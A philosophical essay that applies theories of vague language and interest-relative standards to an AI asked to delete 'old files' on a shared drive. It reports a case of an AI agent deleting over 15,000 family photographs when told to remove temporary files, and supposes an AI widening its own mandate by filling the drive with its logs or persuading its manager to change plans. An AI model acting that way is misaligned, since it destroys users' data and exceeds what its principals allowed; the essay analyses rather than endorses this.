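# Context, interests and the boundaries of what an AI's designers intend

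## Vague instructions and the context they are given in

In the philosophy of language, contextualist and interest-relative theories of vagueness concern words such as "tall", "old" and "enough", which have no obvious cut-off point. These theories hold that the cut-off on a given occasion depends on context, including what people have said so far, what they are comparing and what they need. Philosophers developed them mainly to deal with an ancient paradox about heaps. The same idea has practical relevance to AI systems, because people give them instructions in vague words and for vague purposes.

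Suppose an office manager tells an AI with access to the company's storage, "Delete the old files on the shared drive so that we have enough room." On Monday space is only a little tight, and she would be content if the AI deleted whatever nobody has opened for five years. On Wednesday the office wins a contract that will bring in a lot of video, and files unopened for two years start to look expendable. Does Monday's instruction now cover those files, even though she has said nothing more? If it does, suppose instead that there was no contract, and the drive filled up because the AI had been writing large backups and logs to it. The office needs room just as badly. It would be odd if the AI could widen its own mandate this way, but it is not obvious what prevents it.

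The designer's intent is what the people who build or instruct a system mean it to do, so both the manager and the company that trained the AI count as designers. The boundary of that intent separates acts that fulfil it from acts that do not. The deployment context is the setting in which the system acts: its users, their needs, the available options and the conversation so far. The question is whether a change in the deployment context can move the boundary.

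### What makes a word vague

A word is vague when it has no apparent sharp boundary, so that a small enough difference never seems to change whether it applies. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain unclear even after counting. "Old" is vague in the same way as "many", so the AI may know to the second when someone last opened each file and still be unable to tell from those times which files are old.

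The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to on an occasion of use. On Monday the extension of "old file" might be everything untouched for at least five years, and the five-year threshold is then the standard in force. The content of a word or sentence is what a speaker expresses by it on the occasion, which can stay the same while the things it applies to change. "The largest file on the drive" has the same content all week, even though it applies to a different file once someone uploads a film, whereas the content of "today's files" changes every day.

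A draft that nobody has opened for ten years is clearly an old file, and a file saved this morning is clearly not. No permissible use of "old" would classify either differently. Borderline cases fall between them, and speakers may count these either way. Égré mentions a man 180 centimetres tall, a vessel somewhere between a vase and a bowl, and the question of whether an elevator is a vehicle. People disagree with one another about the elevator and are also inconsistent in their own answers.

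Some uncertainty resembles vagueness but can be resolved by inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. He is a borderline case in the strong sense only if no method of inquiry would settle it. In the office, a backup log may show the age of a file with a corrupted timestamp. A file may be harder to classify even when everyone agrees that it has been untouched for fourteen months.

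Many real failures do not involve borderline cases. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes a venture capitalist who let Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent tidy his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files". The agent deleted more than 15,000 family photographs covering 15 years, which Apple's support staff later helped him to restore. Family photographs are not temporary office files on any permissible use of those words, so a theory of shifting boundaries, which applies only where the wording is open to interpretation, cannot excuse the deletion.

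Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, argues that a word can have borderline cases without being vague, though most philosophers treat such cases as the defining mark of vagueness. For example, a company policy might count files over five years old as "old" and files under three years as "not old", and leave everything between undecided. The gap has exact edges, and nobody would feel that one day's difference could never matter. She thinks a theory of vagueness needs to explain that feeling, which is that vague words seem to tolerate any sufficiently small change but not large ones. (Delia Graff later published as Delia Graff Fara, and her interest-relative theory usually goes under the name Fara.)

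### The paradox, and why theorists looked to context

Tolerance leads directly to trouble. The sorites paradox (from the Greek *soros*, a heap) goes back to Eubulides of Miletus, around 400 BCE, and it works as well for files as for grains:

1. A file last opened 3,650 days ago is old.
2. If a file last opened *n* days ago is old, then so is one last opened *n* − 1 days ago.
3. Therefore a file last opened today is old.

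The first line is plainly true and the last is plainly false. Repeated use of the second line gets from one to the other, so the usual response is to reject the second line. In classical logic, rejecting it has the strange consequence that, for some number of days, a file of that age is old and a file one day newer is not. As Graff points out, anyone who accepts this must explain why nobody can say where the break comes, even when they know every file's date, and why the second line looked so convincing.

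Dependence on context could answer both. If the boundary moves with the circumstances in which people use the word, and comparing two neighbouring files is one of those circumstances, then searching for the boundary may keep moving it. People would find the second line true wherever they tested it and wrongly conclude that it is true everywhere at once.

Vague words depend on context in one familiar way, which is that people apply them relative to a comparison class, the kind of thing in question. Åkerman (2012), in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, observes that the same person can count as tall among professional cyclists but not among professional basketball players. Likewise, a three-year-old file may be old for a lunch rota but recent for a property deed.

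Fixing the comparison class does not remove the vagueness, however. "Tall for a basketball player" is no less vague than "tall". Even when Åkerman tightens the phrase to "tall relative to the class of professional American basketball players in 2010", no tenth of a millimetre seems to make the difference. Sensitivity to a comparison class is therefore not necessary for vagueness, and Åkerman shows that it is not sufficient either. If "tall*" means "above the exact average height of whichever class is relevant", its extension changes with the class, but it is perfectly precise.

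Critics have used this kind of argument against contextualism about vagueness, the view that vagueness is a special kind of dependence on context. They object that vagueness remains even when the context-dependence is removed. Åkerman replies that the argument only rules out identifying vagueness with the familiar kind of context-dependence. That seems right, but contextualists still need to find another kind, one that remains after speakers have settled the comparison class.

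An example from Graff gives some reason to think another kind exists. A casting agent needs an actor one day to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all, and another the next day to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little. On the first day she can turn a man away because he is not bald, and on the second she can tell the same man that he looks the part because at least he is bald. His hair hasn't changed, and on Graff's reading neither has the comparison class, since the agent means "bald for a man" each time, but the standard has. The example relies on a judgement about what the agent could truthfully say, and someone might insist that she spoke loosely on one of the days. Still, it is at least a natural way to talk, and the example closely resembles the office on Monday and Wednesday.

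Theorists disagree about what shifts the boundary of a vague term. Some attribute the shift to the state of the conversation or the speakers' judgements, while Graff attributes it to which differences matter given someone's interests.

### Purposes can be vague too

The purpose of an instruction can be vague even when its words are exact. The manager could avoid the word "old" by writing "Delete every file last opened before 1 January 2022", but her purpose in having the files deleted might still be vague.

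Graff opens her paper with the phrase "enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes". If Smith wants a cup of coffee to wake himself up, it seems undeniable that whenever *n* grains are enough, *n* − 1 are enough too. But if he has put twenty quarters on one pan of a finely calibrated balance and wants to tip it with coffee grounds, nobody is tempted by that principle, because a single grain may well tip the balance. The difference comes from what Smith is trying to do, since the phrase is the same in both cases.

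Graff then checks whether a word in the phrase might be responsible for the paradox after all. It could be "purpose", since it is sometimes unclear whether a person has a given purpose. So she stipulates that Smith acquires a purpose exactly when he types "I hereby intend to do such-and-such" into an electronic diary, and drops it exactly when he types that he no longer intends to. The paradox survives this change. The word could also be "coffee", since a cup diluted drop by drop eventually stops being coffee. But the paradox remains even when she stipulates that whatever Smith brews will clearly count as coffee. That leaves "enough". To call *n* grains enough is to say that, if Smith had them, the lack of more would not prevent him from achieving his purpose. Graff argues that if this is vague, its vagueness comes from the purpose.

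Graff explains this by saying that purposes have achievement conditions, just as sentences have truth conditions. These conditions are states of affairs, and Smith has achieved his purpose if and only if one of them obtains. A teaspoon of coffee does not meet the conditions and a mugful does, but no single drop seems to separate success from failure, so the conditions appear to have no sharp boundary. Graff nevertheless believes that there is a least amount that will satisfy Smith, though he could not find it and it may change.

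Both cases can arise in the office. One megabyte more or less cannot plausibly matter if the manager wants room so that her colleagues can work without worrying about the drive, but it can if she wants to install a program that needs exactly 40 gigabytes. An AI that attended only to the words "enough room" would miss this difference. The exact date in her revised instruction does not help either, because it specifies which files the AI may delete but not whether deleting them achieves what she wanted.

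The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, under which a statement is vague if there are cases for which it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker, had she considered them, would have regarded them as allowed or excluded. The uncertainty arises because the speaker's own habits of language don't settle these cases, not because the listener is ignorant. The entry also reports the view that vagueness belongs primarily to concepts rather than words. So some questions about what the manager intended on Monday may have no answer in her mind for the AI to discover.

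Tenenbaum and Raffman go further in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* and hold that many ordinary ends are vague. Their main example is writing a book, where it is vague how good the book must be and how long the writing may take. No single moment of typing is necessary, yet a writer who skipped every moment would never finish. Even baking a cake is a vague end, since it is unclear just what counts as an acceptable cake. Making room on a drive by deleting small files is similar. No one deletion is needed, so the AI could skip any doubtful file and still succeed, but it cannot skip every file. This gives it some reason to start with the clear cases and, if they free enough space, stop before the doubtful ones.

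*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post about their paper, denies that any of these aims is plausibly vague. On this view, an interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, with no vague line between success and failure, and it would be strange for an author to aim at some vague level of sufficiency. Perhaps the manager, too, prefers more free space to less and weighs it against the loss of useful files. That may well describe some of her preferences better than achievement conditions do. But she did ask for *enough* room, and a file is either deleted or kept. Somebody will ask afterwards whether the AI did what she meant, and answering that requires a threshold even if her underlying preferences had none.

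### Three changes that look alike

When the AI deletes a file on Wednesday that it would have spared on Monday, at least three different things could have happened.

What counts as old can change because the facts change while the standard stays fixed. If "old" means untouched for two years, a file becomes old once two years have passed, even though nobody's needs have changed. But a change in the facts doesn't always make a word apply to new things. Graff considers a freak accident that kills all the tall basketball players. The tallest survivor does not automatically become tall for a basketball player, because what is typical for a kind is not just an average over its present members. By the same reasoning, an AI that deletes every file over five years old does not thereby make the four-year-old files old.

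The standard for what counts as an old file may have changed while the manager's intention stayed the same. All week she has wanted the AI to make enough room by clearing out what the office can spare. When the video contract arrives, the minimum age for an old file falls from five years to two, but she has not changed her mind about anything. Graff allows for this in the case of desires. What would satisfy a desire for coffee may shift as different options become available, and Graff regards such shifting as the essence of a vague desire. But Graff has subtle shifts in mind, and a drop from five years to two is not subtle. The coffee example alone cannot show that an intention stays the same through a change that large.

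Philosophers also describe a moving standard in two ways, which Åkerman calls indexical and non-indexical contextualism. On the first, "old" expresses a different property on Wednesday, so the content has changed. On the second, it expresses the same property throughout, but whether a file has that property depends on more than its age, and only the extension has changed. The choice affects how one describes the AI's conduct. An AI that deletes the two-year-old files may be carrying out the same request the manager made on Monday if the content stays the same, or acting on a request she has not yet made if the content changes.

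Or the manager may have replaced the intention, for example by deciding to buy more storage and keep everything, or to empty the drive and sell it. The old boundary is then where it always was, but it belongs to a plan she has given up. Smith's diary would show the difference, because only a replacement needs a new entry. Managers keep no such diary, so an AI that sees her shrug at the loss of a two-year-old file may be unable to tell whether her standard has dropped or she has changed her mind.

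The AI could also bring about any of these changes itself. It could change which files pass a fixed test of age by opening them or leaving them unopened. It could talk the manager into a different plan. The most awkward possibility is that it could fill the drive with its own logs. More files may then count as old than when the AI began, even though every timestamp is accurate and the manager still wants what she wanted before.

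## How conversation and judgement set a boundary

Instructions are usually part of a longer exchange. Before it deletes anything, the AI might show the manager a spreadsheet that nobody has opened for 20 months and ask whether it is old. She says yes. Neither the spreadsheet nor her need for space has changed, but on some contextualist theories her answer helps determine which files are old. Åkerman distinguishes two versions of this idea. On the pragmatic or conversational version, whether a borderline file is old depends on what people have said and accepted. On the psychological version, it depends on the state of mind that disposes someone to call the file old, whether or not she says so.

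### The record of a conversation

The conversational version takes its main device from Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), which compares a conversation to a baseball game. Each stage of a baseball game has a score, which for Lewis includes the inning, strikes, balls and outs as well as the runs. The score determines what the players may correctly do next, and their actions change it according to rules. A conversation likewise has a running record of such things as what everyone is taking for granted, which cat "the cat" refers to and how precisely people are speaking. Lewis identifies this record with whatever the participants' "mental scoreboards" register, and he declines to say exactly what those are.

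Lewis is most interested in the one point where the comparison fails. A batter who walks to first base after only three balls has broken the rules, and his walking does not turn three balls into four. But in a conversation, if someone says "Even George could win" and nobody objects, everyone proceeds as if George had not been a leading candidate. Lewis calls this accommodation. When a remark is true or otherwise acceptable only if the record is a certain way, the record tends to become that way, within limits and so long as nobody objects.

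Lewis applies this to vagueness. There are many reasonable places to draw the line between bald and not bald, and nothing in how people use the word makes one of them right. People treat a sentence as true if it is true on enough of these lines. Lewis calls such a sentence "true enough", and how many lines are enough varies with the conversation. If a speaker says "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, standards of precision fall, and "France is hexagonal" becomes true enough as well. If somebody instead points out how little Italy resembles a boot, standards rise and "France is hexagonal" is no longer true enough. Lewis observes that standards rise more easily than they fall, but doesn't explain why. He insists that a speaker who forces standards up has not refuted what people said earlier, because it was true enough at the time.

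In another of Lewis's examples, which is closer to office work, one person, the "master", controls another, the "slave", by telling him what he may and may not do. If the master says that a forbidden action is permissible, the boundary of permissible conduct expands to make his statement true. Lewis admits that this rule doesn't settle which actions become permissible when the master says only that *some* actions of a certain kind are. Perhaps the ones that were closest to permissible beforehand do, but that requires a ranking of forbidden actions, which can itself change as people talk. An AI faces much the same problem when its manager says "Fine, you can delete some of the videos".

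Either party to a conversation can change the standard for a vague word if the other doesn't object, but only the master's words change what is permissible. This difference matters when a permission is vague. The AI cannot gain permission to delete two-year-old files by claiming to have it. But if it says that two-year-old files are old, and the manager doesn't object, it may have changed the standard for "old", on which its permission depends.

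Lewis mentions the sorites paradox only in a parenthesis, where he notes that reasoning can preserve truth without preserving the property of being true enough. Hans Kamp built a theory around the paradox in 1981, and Elbourne (2019), in *Vagueness, contextualism, and ellipsis*, credits him with originating contextualism about vagueness. Kamp's principle, as Elbourne quotes it, is that if two objects are observationally indistinguishable in the relevant respects, then either both satisfy the vague word or neither does. People influenced by this principle unconsciously adjust the word's extension when they consider two neighbouring cases, so that it includes both. The principle is too narrow for files, since an AI can tell any two apart by their timestamps. Later theorists require only that the cases be similar enough.

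On Scott Soames's view, the rules for a vague word are incomplete, so speakers have discretion over the cases those rules leave open. Soames (2003), in *Higher Order Vagueness*, describes someone learning "blue" by accepting pairs of rules about particular shades. One rule in each pair gives a sufficient condition for applying the word, and the other gives a sufficient condition for withholding it. At some point the learner counts as having learned the word, even if some shades fall under no rule. Åkerman reports, from a book Soames published in 1999, that using this discretion in one case also sets a standard for others. If people accept that Fred is tall, then anyone taller than Fred counts as tall, and so does anyone of sufficiently similar height.

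Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, agrees that a competent speaker can sometimes go either way, even after everyone has settled the comparison class. He adds an account of how speakers take judgements back. He holds that nobody can competently judge two marginally different things differently within the same conversational context. So if a speaker calls one man bald and then says that a man with marginally more hair is not bald, she has changed the context, and her earlier judgement is no longer part of the conversational record.

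### Which other files now count

The manager has agreed that a file untouched for 20 months is old. If the AI had suggested this, its suggestion alone would not have established the point. *Scorekeeping* (2018) says that to assert something is to take on a commitment and to propose adding a claim to the common ground, which is what the participants treat as established. The AI's claim would join the common ground once the manager agreed, or perhaps if she didn't object.

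Files of the same kind that have gone unopened for longer than 20 months now count as old too. The survey chapter *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* illustrates this with a hundred bottles of wine, priced from $1 to $100 in one-dollar steps. Before anyone speaks, a person may call the $50 bottle expensive, call it not expensive, or decline to say. Once the group has accepted that it is expensive, anyone asked about the $51 bottle must call it expensive too and can no longer decline to say.

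Slightly newer files are harder to classify. On Soames's rule, a file untouched for one day less than 20 months is also old. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* supports a weaker rule. Someone who has called the $51 bottle expensive cannot then deny that the $50 bottle is expensive, but she can remain undecided about it. This seems closer to how people behave, since a manager who agrees that one file is old and hesitates over the next is not taking anything back. Soames's rule lets the AI treat the newer file as old and delete it, but on the weaker rule nobody has yet agreed that the file is old, so the AI has a reason to ask.

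Soames's rule also needs a stopping point. If every file that counted as old through similarity made the next newer file count too, judging one file old would eventually make the file saved this morning count as old. So the rule has to measure similarity only from files that people have actually judged. This is probably what Soames intends, since on Åkerman's account the standard depends on what assertions people have made. How much newer a file can be and still count as similar is itself vague. In *Keeping Vague Score*, Carter instead avoids the problem through logic. Entailment in his theory is non-transitive, so a chain of valid steps need not make a valid argument.

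People can set a boundary without discussing it. Suppose only the $40 and the $60 bottles are left, and both are borderline. "The expensive bottle is French" then refers to the $60 bottle, and anyone who accepts the remark can't comfortably deny that this bottle is expensive. "Delete the old backup" would work the same way if the drive held one backup from 14 months ago and another from 30 months ago. If the backups were a day apart, the manager would have to say "the older backup". *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* treats these cases as easy to explain through accommodation but difficult to explain through attention alone, because attending to both bottles does not obviously make only one of them expensive.

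Entries can also be removed from the record. Sweeney's *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance* quotes an example from Shapiro in which people judge a row of men one by one, each with slightly more hair than the last. They call number 974 bald and then declare that number 975 is not. The two men hardly differ, so the verdict on 975 implicitly withdraws the verdict on 974, along with a few of the verdicts before it. In the same way, if the manager later says that a file one day newer than the spreadsheet is not old, she implicitly withdraws her agreement that the spreadsheet is old. But the AI may have deleted the spreadsheet by then, and withdrawing the judgement would not restore it.

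### Judgement and the forced march

Diana Raffman's papers of 1994 and 1996 start from what happens in a speaker's mind. Kennedy (2006), in the seminar handout *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity*, explains that Raffman separates two kinds of judgement. People categorise a single thing by comparing it with a prototype or standard, and they discriminate between two things by judging whether they are the same or different. When the manager looks at one file, she asks whether it is like a typical old file. When she looks at two files whose ages differ by a day, she puts them in the same category. In a long enough series these judgements conflict, because she must change category somewhere but never wants to do so between neighbouring files.

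Raffman resolves the conflict by adding a second kind of context. The external context includes the comparison class and the topic of conversation. The internal context consists of the psychological properties that dispose a person to judge one way or the other, given the external context. Both help to fix the extension of a vague word, so the extension can change when someone's state of mind changes, even if nobody has spoken.

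The phenomenon that needs explaining is clearest in the forced march, a version of the sorites in which someone must give a verdict on every case. Suppose the AI shows the manager a series of files, starting with one untouched for ten years and ending with one opened today, each last opened a day later than the one before. She must say whether each file is old. She starts with yes and, if she understands the word, switches to no at some point before the end. She might switch at 640 days on one run and at 580 on another, or somewhere else if the AI starts with the newest file. She need not have learned anything between runs, and it is hard to point to a mistake in any of them.

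Raffman compares the switch to the moment when an ambiguous picture suddenly looks different. The new category takes over and spreads backwards across several of the preceding items. Kennedy's example is a series of 100 colour chips running from red to orange, with a shift at chip 46. When a viewer considers it with chip 45, chip 46 is red, but when she goes on to consider it with chip 47, it is not. She never places two neighbours on different sides while she is considering them together. That is how, on Raffman's theory, searching for the boundary keeps moving it. (Graff also holds that things whose similarity people are attending to must count alike, but she derives this from people's interests.)

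Kennedy worries that the theory requires "not tall" and even "borderline tall" to correspond to psychological categories, and it is not obvious that they do. "Not old" raises the same doubt, because it covers everything from last spring's invoices to a document someone is still typing.

Raffman has given up contextualism. Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words* reports that Raffman's 2014 book argues that a vague word has several permissible ranges of application even in a fixed context. The manager may stop at 640 days or at 580, and neither marks a boundary in the meaning of "old", even for her at that moment. In Raffman's words, "the semantics is multiple, not variable". The book also describes an experiment that found hysteresis in how competent speakers apply vague words, meaning that a response depends on the path that led to it. This is good evidence about how people judge,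 but it does not favour either of Raffman's theories, because it is compatible with both the earlier one, on which the extension moves, and the later one, on which it stays fixed.

### Acceptable or true

Contextualists have used the forced march to argue that the word's extension must change as the manager answers. Each of her answers seems fine, and she is plainly competent with the word. If the extension stayed fixed, some of her answers would be false and her two runs would contradict each other.

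Åkerman replies that an answer can be acceptable without being true. A person may acceptably tell a friend that she likes his new jacket when she does not. Someone who has to classify something without adequate grounds may reasonably choose either category for the time being, but this does not show that her classification is correct. The conversational record explains why each answer was acceptable when she gave it, whether or not the extension changed. Åkerman makes a similar point about tolerance. If attending to two similar files disposes people to judge them alike, that disposition is enough to explain why they find the second line of the sorites convincing, and claiming that it also makes the line true adds nothing.

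A contextualist could answer that when the meaning of "old" and the age of a file leave open whether it is old, only people's judgements could settle the matter. But perhaps nothing settles it. As Åkerman notes, a word's meaning can be incomplete with nothing in the context to complete it. Contextualists need a further argument that judgement settles such cases, and the forced march does not provide one.

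Two readings of Lewis each fit part of his 1979 paper. Åkerman reads him as keeping the extensions of vague words fixed, with the record covering only what is acceptable or true enough. Ball, in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, reads him as saying that the factors that affect an assertion's truth value tend to shift to make the assertion true. Lewis mostly discusses vagueness in terms of what is true enough, but he says outright that the boundary of the permissible moves so that the master's statement is *true*.

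For an AI following instructions, permission is often what matters, and the right person's agreement can provide it. But people agree to things for many reasons. The manager may call the spreadsheet old because she is tired of questions or doesn't want to argue about one file. Her agreement may well permit the AI to delete the spreadsheet, but it is weaker evidence that it was among the files she meant on Monday.

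Sweeney objects that the changes of context in Shapiro's version are ad hoc. When "974 is bald" and "975 is not bald" conflict, why drop the earlier verdict rather than the later one? Lewis's rule of accommodation gives some answer, because it adjusts the record to whatever someone has just said, though Sweeney thinks Lewis also needs to explain which standards win. The other, more serious problem is that removing a verdict may only move the sharp break. Suppose that "974 is bald" comes off the record because the speakers are now disposed to deny it. If the record registers that disposition, it contains "973 is bald" next to "974 is not bald", and the break has moved one place down the row. Letting the change spread further back only moves the break further.

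Sweeney proposes dropping the requirement that speakers treat neighbouring cases alike. This follows Mark Sainsbury's point that although nobody ever *has* to draw a line between two neighbouring cases, it does not follow that nobody *may*. The point is useful for an AI that has to sort the whole drive, which faces a forced march of its own because it must either delete or keep each file. It could pick 600 days as the cutoff, tell the manager and apply that line consistently, without claiming that the 600th day is special. Raffman's later theory would also allow this.

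### Ordinary reasoning and fixed contexts

Rosanna Keefe argued in 2007 that if the extensions of vague words shift as easily as contextualists suppose, much ordinary reasoning is at risk of equivocation. Åkerman illustrates this with two borderline red books. Someone calls the first book red, then the second, and concludes that both are red. If "red" can change its extension whenever attention moves, it may have done so before the conclusion, and this apparently valid argument would then equivocate. The speaker might not notice, because contextualists need the shifts to go unnoticed to explain why the sorites is so persuasive.

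Shapiro replies in *Vagueness and Context* that Keefe's arguments rely on too narrow a conception of context. He adds that they resemble arguments against other context-sensitive theories, and that those arguments have several known responses. Åkerman considers another response, which is to add a phrase such as "relative to the relevant factors at time T" to keep the extension fixed. This would save arguments that contained the phrase, but people hardly ever use such phrases. The objection seems stronger against the psychological version. On the conversational version, the verdict on the first book stays on the record until something removes it, and calling a second book red would not normally do so.

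In 2003 Jason Stanley objected to indexical contextualism, the view that vague words work like the indexical "here". He observed that indexicals keep their content when a speaker leaves a repeated verb phrase unspoken. "John likes me and Bill does too" cannot mean that John and Bill like different people, even if a different person says the second half. Elbourne sets out the version of the sorites that Stanley built on this. Someone points at piles of sand, each with one grain fewer than the last, and says, "If that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is", and so on to the end. The word "heap" occurs only once. If it behaves like "me", its content never changes, yet the argument is just as tempting, so a shift in content cannot be what makes it tempting.

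Non-indexical contextualists can reply that only the extension shifts and that Stanley has refuted a claim they don't make. Jonathan Ellis and Joshua Gert have defended indexical contextualists by replying that vague words may be an exception to the pattern. Raffman also replied to Stanley in a 2005 paper, which *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* cites for the idea that the shift is in the comparison class people are attending to.

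Elbourne disputes the pattern itself. He imagines somebody saying "Sarah likes the current government and… Mary does now" so slowly that a communist coup takes place partway through. We naturally take this to mean that Sarah likes the old government and Mary likes the new one, although "current" occurs only once. In another example, a racing commentator says that Jones is the current leader and then, as another car overtakes, "well, wait, now Smith is!" These examples convincingly show that the pattern has exceptions. But in both, the word "now" alerts the listener to a change, and nothing in Stanley's sentence about heaps does that. So Elbourne has shown that "heap" could change its content partway through such a sentence, but not that it does.

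A variant that Åkerman credits to Elia Zardini is meant to work against both kinds of contextualism. It adds the phrase "relative to the current standings of the relevant contextual factors", which is supposed to hold everything fixed, to the claim that the first man is tall, and then runs down the line as Stanley's sentence does. Contextualists can respond that nobody has reliable intuitions about a phrase that makes sense only to people who know the theory. Or they can say that the description of the context is itself vague, in which case the phrase has not removed the vagueness. Åkerman cites a 2010 paper he wrote with Patrick Greenough that discusses these replies. Elbourne adds that the contextual factors operate below conscious awareness, and he doubts that speakers can fix them just by mentioning them.

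Fixing the context can stop a boundary from shifting without making it sharp. The manager in the office example might write, "By 'old' I mean whatever I would have called old at nine on Monday." If this fixes the context, Wednesday's contract will not change what the instruction covers. But she will still have trouble saying whether a file untouched for 20 months counted as old at nine on Monday. Contextualists and their critics can disagree about why.

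### What an instruction would then cover

On the conversational version, Monday's instruction covers the clearly old files and any others that the manager and the AI have since accepted as old. A transcript would show much of where the boundary is, but not all of it, because silence can amount to acceptance and because, as Lewis points out, a conspicuous event enters the record even if nobody mentions it. Everybody in the office may therefore take the video contract for granted by Wednesday afternoon. But on the face of it, that adds only the fact that the contract exists. For two-year-old files to count as old, somebody would have to say something that required a lower standard, and the others would have to let it stand.

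The psychological version applies even without the remark. If the contract has left the manager disposed to call two-year-old files old, they are old relative to her, even if she has not thought about the drive all day. The AI would have to predict her judgements, and a transcript would be only one source of evidence about them. It would also have to decide which of her judgements to predict, since the file at which she changes her answer might depend on whether she starts from the oldest or the newest.

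On this version, each speaker in effect has her own context, which raises a further difficulty when an AI sorts the files by itself. Suppose the manager would call a file old after 640 days untouched and the AI, if it has relevant dispositions, would call it old after 400. A file untouched for 500 days is then old relative to the AI but not to the manager, and neither is mistaken about the word. If the AI ought to keep the file, that is because the manager gave the instruction.

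## How interests set a boundary

If the standard for "old" depends on what people say or are disposed to judge, the video contract can lower it only by changing one of those. That seems a roundabout explanation of why the contract matters. A more direct one is that the office now needs more room, so keeping a two-year-old file is more of a burden than before. On Graff's interest-relative theory, needs like this directly help determine whether sentences with vague words are true or false. She uses "interests" to cover both purposes and desires, and she traces the vagueness of words to the vagueness of interests.

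Graff first sets out constraints on how people can use vague words, which philosophers could accept even if they disagree about logic. She then proposes an analysis of what these words mean and derives the most surprising constraint from it.

### Four constraints on a standard

People have some leeway in choosing a standard, as with the casting agent's two uses of "bald". Graff also imagines asking someone to hand her a book that is a very light greyish blue. If the books around it are a light greyish red, she can ask for "the blue one". If they are a rich cobalt blue, she can ask for "the gray one". She takes both descriptions to be true, although nothing can be blue and grey at once. No comparison class could explain the change, because the surrounding books do not form a kind with a typical colour.

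But people cannot use these words any way they like. Graff lists four types of constraint on the standards they can use:

1. Clear-case constraints: some things count on every standard and others on none. "Blue" always applies to a clear afternoon sky, and nobody can use "green" so that it applies to the colour of the sun.
2. Relational constraints: if something meets the standard for "tall", so does anything of the same height or taller.
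3. Coordination constraints: nothing can meet the standards for "rich" and "poor" together, and it must be possible to meet neither.
4. Similarity constraints: if two things are saliently similar in the relevant respect, meaning that people are actively attending to the similarity, then the standard cannot count one in and the other out.

Clear-case constraints require that, in the office, a draft untouched for ten years always counts as old and this week's payroll file never does. Under relational constraints, if a file untouched for two years is old, so is a similar one untouched for three. Coordination constraints prevent a file from being both old and new, though many files may be neither. Graff regards these three types as uncontroversial, but stresses that even with the fourth type, they do not pick out a single standard.

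She defends the similarity constraint with examples. Someone asks her whether two suspicious men in an airport, both not much over five foot eleven, are tall. She may be free to answer yes or no. But one man is only just noticeably shorter than the other, so she can't say that one is tall and the other isn't. In her second example, a teacher splits her class into two basketball teams by height. The teacher can then truly say that the tall students are on the A team, even if the heights form a smooth curve and she might have split the class at a slightly different point. Nobody is comparing the shortest child on one team with the tallest on the other, so a boundary can fall between them despite their similarity.

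The constraint leads to Graff's version of the idea that looking for the boundary keeps moving it. When the manager compares a file untouched for 600 days with one untouched for 599, their similarity becomes salient, so either both are old or neither is. The boundary is therefore never between the two files she is comparing.

Kamp and Soames have similar constraints, but theirs depend on what people have already accepted about one of two similar things, whether or not anyone notices the similarity. On Graff's version, if the manager agrees that a 20-month-old spreadsheet is old, that judgment does not by itself extend to a slightly newer file that nobody has compared with it.

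### Significantly more than a norm

Graff concedes that the similarity constraint may still seem mysterious, and she explains it through an analysis of what vague adjectives mean. To call a car expensive, on her analysis, is to attribute to it the property of costing a lot, which is the property of costing significantly more than some norm. An old file is likewise one that has gone unopened for significantly longer than some norm. In a simplified notation, the condition is:

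G(x) !> NORM(G)(P)

Here x is the thing being described, such as a particular file. G is the measure that goes with the adjective, such as cost for "expensive" or age for "old", and G(x) is how much of it x has. P is the property that defines the comparison class, such as being an office file. NORM(G)(P) is the normal amount of G for things with property P, so NORM(age)(office file) is the normal age of an office file. The sign !> means "is significantly greater than". Whether a difference is significant depends on people's interests as well as on its size.

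Graff adapted this from an earlier account by Kennedy, in which the relation was roughly "at least as great as". Her change allows a file to exceed the norm without being old. If the norm is 12 months, a file untouched for 13 months is past it, but the extra month may not matter to anyone. Comparatives such as "older than" don't depend on interests, since they only require one amount to be greater than the other. An AI can therefore rank every file on the drive by age without knowing what the office needs. It has to know that only to decide how far down the ranking "old" extends.

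There is more than one kind of norm. Graff says that a twenty-year-old dog is old for a dog because it has lived much longer than dogs normally do, but someone may also call a fourteen-year-old dog old, perhaps because it is well past the peak age of good health. A friend who opens her refrigerator before a huge party can say there is a lot of beer in it because it is a lot for a refrigerator, even though she knows it is too little for the guests. In the office, a tax record untouched for three years might be old judged by how often people normally open files, but not by how long the office has to keep them. Choosing the wrong norm could do more damage than misjudging the threshold by a few months.

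The context has to supply the comparison class, the kind of norm and the person whose interests count. Graff holds that "old" then expresses a single property, but that which files have it can change with the person's interests, even if no file's age changes. As Kennedy puts it, the content is always the same. On this theory, an AI that deletes two-year-old files on Wednesday may still be carrying out Monday's request.

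The analysis works best for adjectives, because each comes with a scale on which things can rank higher or lower. Graff notes that nouns have no such scale and would need separate treatment. A heap, for example, has to resemble something that could result from pouring, so a pyramid of soup cans is not a heap. Kennedy also finds it unclear how the theory extends beyond words that come in degrees. An instruction to delete "old" files fits the formula well, but one to delete "junk" does not, since junk may be old, duplicated, trivial or ugly.

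### The same for present purposes

Graff's explanation of the similarity constraint starts with a small child watching her make coffee. A couple of grains spill from the scoop, and the child, who thinks the scoop is a measuring device, wonders why Graff doesn't replace them. Graff might explain that the amounts with and without those grains are the same for present purposes. The amounts actually differ, and her purposes cannot change that. But she wants to make the coffee efficiently as well as get a decent amount of it. Replacing the grains would take time, and she would be unlikely to notice the difference. Her interests on the whole therefore require her to behave as if the amounts were equal.

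More generally, two things are the same for present purposes in some respect when the drawbacks of discriminating between them in that respect outweigh the benefits. Discriminating has to mean more than knowing that they differ, since Graff knows that some grains have spilled. She suggests treating it as a matter of behaviour. An AI that can see exactly when someone last opened each of two files would then discriminate between them only if it acted on the difference, for example by keeping one and deleting the other.

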